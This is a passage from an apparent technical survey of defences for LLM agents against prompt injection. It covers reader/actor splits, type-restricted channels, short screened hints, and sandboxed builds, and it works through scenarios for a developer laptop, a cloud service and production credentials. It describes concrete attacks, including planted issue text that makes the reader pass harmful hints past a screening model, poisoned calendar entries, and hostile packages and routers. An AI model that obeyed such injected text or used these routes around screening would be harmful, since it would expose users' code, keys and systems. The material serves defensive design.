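| Replication and voting | In part: copies may share a mistake | Fails: every copy reads the same page | In part: needs independent tools for the same job | In part: needs mostly honest hosts |
| Encrypted functions | Fails: hides code without limiting it | Fails: the model still has to read the text | In part: could hide simple queries | In part: far too slow for large models |
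| Dividing the task | In part: the author can't release its own code | In part: the reader can't act but can mislead | In part: the tool never holds the key | In part: the host never holds the key but sees the rest |

Attested hardware came later than these methods and belongs only in the last column.

Jansen and Karygiannis describe replication and voting, in which several copies of an agent do the same work on different hosts and each stage passes on only the copies it considers valid. This works if most hosts are honest and honest copies get equivalent results. A developer could run the same tests on machines from two cloud companies and compare the outcomes.

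### Dividing a task by authority

The older remedy in the last row of the table gives the sensitive steps to an agent that stays in one place. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a "window shopping" agent that visits vendors' sites to find prices and availability. When it finds a good offer, a fixed agent on the home platform or another trusted machine completes the sale and signs the receipt with its private key. A hostile vendor can destroy the window shopper, but the owner can tolerate that loss because the shopper can't move money or sign anything. The shopper also poses less risk to vendors because it only reads public information. Farmer and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in which the agent reserves a seat and the customer pays.

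The agent loses some independence in return. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of an auction in which the agent must reach a trusted machine before signing a bid. If that machine doesn't answer, the other bidders may not wait.

Dividing the agent also leaves the shopper's results unchecked. If American's server has raised the stored United fare, the fixed agent will sign for the wrong flight. The fixed agent could refuse any price above a limit, but it can't tell that a cheaper fare existed.

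### Splitting the reader from the actor

The Dual LLM pattern similarly divides a language-model agent's work between an untrusted session that reads strangers' text and a trusted session that acts. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the two sessions different access tokens, the credentials that outside services check. Only the trusted session's token gives access to the user's private data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a persistent agent that keeps memory about the user and starts a separate agent for each task. A filter passes each task agent only the data its task needs.

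How useful such an agent remains depends on what the reader may tell the actor. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's bug-fixing agent, the reader studies the issue and the code, then returns a bug category, an estimated fix size and a list of code regions, each with a file number and line numbers. For the test repair, it might return "off-by-one bug, file 212, lines 40 to 62". A planner that never sees the issue writes three repair plans. A judge that has seen the issue picks one by its number, and the actor carries it out on a clean copy of the project.

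*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later design by some of the same Berkeley researchers, allows free text but keeps it very short. The reader sees the issue and every step the actor has taken. Before each new step, it can send the actor a hint of up to 100 characters. Hints can be this short because they only have to supply what the actor is missing. A separate model screens each hint for injections, and the actor's instructions describe hints as untrusted background.

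Both teams tested bug fixing with GPT-5.2, but they selected different issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Jacob and colleagues produced the shopping and scheduling results with GPT-4o.

| Task and what the reader may pass on | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, split | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
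| Bug fixing, nothing | 61.2% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, 100-character hints | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, numbers and fixed choices | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Shopping, two scores for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, a list of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |

An actor that receives nothing from the reader has no information about what to fix, and it solved none of the 232 issues. Limiting the reader's messages to numbers and fixed choices reduced the bug-fixing agent's successes by about a third. The same limit didn't reduce the successes of the shopping and scheduling agents, because they need only a score or a time from the untrusted party.

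In bug fixing, the split agent with hints solved three more issues than the undefended agent, but the hints roughly doubled the price per issue. On AgentDojo's office tasks, hints of up to 200 characters left the overall score about the same, but completed tasks in the Slack group fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

### What gets through in the summary

The zeros in the table mean that the actor never carried out an injected instruction, but it can still act on a false report. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Even if the agent's plan is fixed, a malicious calendar entry can change the email's contents.

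*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models the problem by comparing a language-model agent with a reference agent that can only execute the plan. At each step, the language-model agent either takes the plan's next step or makes a call prompted by injected text. A fixed plan rules out the extra call. But if the plan gives one reader both a stranger's email and the user's private notes, text in the email can cause that reader to copy the notes into a reply already in the plan.

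Restricting the reader to numbers leaves room for the same kind of deception. A commenter who controls the bug-fixing reader could report the password-checking code as the faulty region and "incorrect conditional logic" as the bug category. The planner would then look for a fault in sound code and might weaken it. Jacob and colleagues accept that their method doesn't prevent this and treat it as a separate problem from injection. Their shopping agent has some protection because it uses the median score from all of a product's reviews, so one hostile review can move the result only a little. This form of voting fails if the attacker writes most of the reviews.

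The amount of information that can pass also differs greatly. In a project of 4,096 files with up to 1,024 lines each, a code region takes 12 bits for the file, 10 for each line number and 3 for its role, which the reader picks from a list of eight. A hint of 100 characters, each one of 95 printable characters, can carry almost 19 times as much:

$$12 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 35 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \log_2 95 \approx 657 \text{ bits}$$

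Hu and colleagues tested their hints against an attacker who knew the design. A program searched for hints that would persuade the actor to delete a file or write a secret code into one. The attacker then added text to the issue telling the reader to copy such a hint word for word, and the reader always did. None of these hints worked on the actor in a single step. Over whole tasks, harmful hints got past the screening model in 57 of 232 runs, and the actor carried out the harmful command in 11 of those (4.7% of all runs).

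The team reran each of the 11 cases five times and none succeeded, so chance plays a large part. But an attacker who planted the text in 15 issues would still succeed at least once about half the time if the attempts were independent, since $1 - 0.953^{15} \approx 0.51$. The team didn't test attacks spread over several hints. The limit applies to each hint separately, so a 30-step task could let through 3,000 characters. The output of the actor's commands also enters the actor's context directly, so a hostile package could put instructions in its installation messages.

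The issue comment that recommends a package can pass as a hint without any of these tricks, because it is short and contains no instruction. The actor therefore needs its own limits, whatever the reader sends.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, starts from this assumption. Its reader component searches untrusted memory and is instructed to copy values exactly and cite their source. A separate interpreter, not the reader, then enforces every safety rule.

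Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to building software. A fetching step downloads packages and sees only public lockfiles, which list the exact versions a project uses. The agent that builds the program has no network access and can't run the result, although the build instructions run inside its sandbox. Another agent receives the finished program, identified by its fingerprint, can't change it, and writes only to a fresh folder. In the test repair, a hostile package could still spoil the build, but it would have no connection for sending out the project's code. L3M supports this arrangement but doesn't require it.

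### Protections that get in each other's way

Jansen and Karygiannis warn that the classic techniques are not all compatible. For example, a customer may want to hide an agent from a host that needs to inspect what it runs. Environmental key generation, one of the methods they describe, has this problem. The agent carries part of its code in encrypted form and can compute the key only when it encounters a certain condition, such as a particular phrase in a search. Nobody can learn from the agent's code what it is looking for or what it will do. But hosts usually restrict code that an agent creates while running because they consider it unsafe, and a host cannot distinguish the protected code from a hidden attack.

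Path histories create a similar conflict, because an owner may want to keep the agent's route private while a host may refuse any agent that has visited certain hosts. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest reversible anonymity, in which a platform conceals an agent's identity from other agents but can determine it when necessary and legal. This protects the agents' owners from one another but not from the platform.

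Logs help an owner find out who caused harm, but they also collect secrets and can be used to stop services. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that leave credentials and logs on disk in plain text. A later, harmless request to read "the recent log" can bring a credential into the model's context. Jansen and Karygiannis note that many security policies shut down any service that writes to a log once the log is full, so one agent could halt the others by producing thousands of failed logins.

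Tracing, path histories and protected results all reveal harm after it has happened. That is enough when the developer can reverse the harm, as with an edit to a file, but not when it is a payment to a thief, a published secret or a deleted database with no backup. Detection also deters only hosts that can be found and have something to lose, which may not be true of an anonymous router seller. Actions that can't be undone need a protection that works beforehand, even if it slows the agent down.

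### The developer's laptop

The developer in the test repair wants to protect the project, the other files and keys on the laptop, and the product that will contain the patch. The commenter, the package's author and the search company are strangers, and the developer has no reason to trust code the model just wrote. The usual way of running local agents increases the risk. A developer who builds on a software library decides what rights the resulting program has, but an agent like OpenClaw, as Zhang and colleagues note, runs with all of the user's rights.

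The developer should therefore run the commands, the package and any skill in a container that holds the project and no keys. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* provides a quick check on this choice. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, a session should have at most two of these properties: it handles untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The repair session reads the issue page and edits files, so it already has two of the properties and shouldn't have the keys. If the project's code is secret, the session has all three, and the developer can have a separate session read the page.

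That reader can return the likely location of the bug and the name and version of the package. The developer approves the package, a fetching step downloads it, and the tests run without a network connection. Connecting directly to the model provider removes the router. The developer reads the changes before accepting the patch.

The container does not reduce the risk that the package is harmful in a way that appears only in the finished product, or that the patch is wrong in a case neither the tests nor the developer noticed. The provider also still sees all the code that enters the context.

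### A cloud service with many customers

A company that runs agents for thousands of customers has to protect its own machines and every customer's code and keys. It can't trust any of the agents, because a customer may be malicious and an honest customer's agent may have read a hostile page. The customers have reason to distrust one another, and some will distrust the company too.

Protecting the company and separating the customers is the easier part, because the company is the host. It can give each customer a separate virtual machine, erase the machine after use, limit its processor time and memory, and keep the service's keys outside it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a test in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands succeeded against agents running without isolation.

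A customer who distrusts the company needs hardware that hides the virtual machine from the company's own software. Forough and colleagues review several such products, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 can extend the protection to the graphics processor, but the agent's memory store and tools may still run outside the protected machine. Encrypted computation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it takes 100 to 10,000 times as long, so a one-second model call would take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours.

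Once the company can't read a customer's machine, it also can't see whether the agent inside is preparing to attack someone else. It can still limit the machine's network destinations, outgoing data and processor time from outside. It can also record which customer rented which machine, much like reversible anonymity. An agent that attacks a third party through a permitted address may go unnoticed until the victim complains, so the record identifies the customer only after the damage is done.

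### Production credentials behind a router

Suppose an online shop has an agent that diagnoses faults in its live systems. The agent can use the password for the order database, and another firm's router carries the agent's requests to the model. The shop wants to protect the password, its customers' data and its ability to keep trading. The shop can't trust the router or the customer messages that the agent reads in the logs.

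The window-shopping arrangement fits this case well. The agent investigates through an account that can read logs but change nothing. A small fixed program on the shop's own machine holds the password, so the password never enters the model's context and the router can't copy it. The program accepts only a few requests, such as restarting a named service or refunding an order up to a set amount.

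The router can still return any request that the fixed program accepts, so irreversible requests need confirmation through a separate path. A person can confirm them on a screen that shows the exact request but not the model's explanation, which the router could have rewritten.

The shop could also use voting, putting the same question to a model from another provider over a direct connection and acting only if both models choose the same request. This is practical because the list of requests is short; it would be harder with patches, since two honest models would rarely write identical ones. Voting fails if both models have read the same hostile message in the logs.

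The router still reads everything that enters the context, including customers' details from the logs. The shop can remove some of these details first, as the task-agent filter does. Signed responses or an attested router would help if the shop could find either, but it is simpler to use a direct connection for any session that touches live systems. The router can then handle work that contains no secrets and has results the shop can check before using them. If the shop has to keep the router for live systems, it should assume that a hostile operator will see the logs and choose the most damaging request that the fixed program allows.
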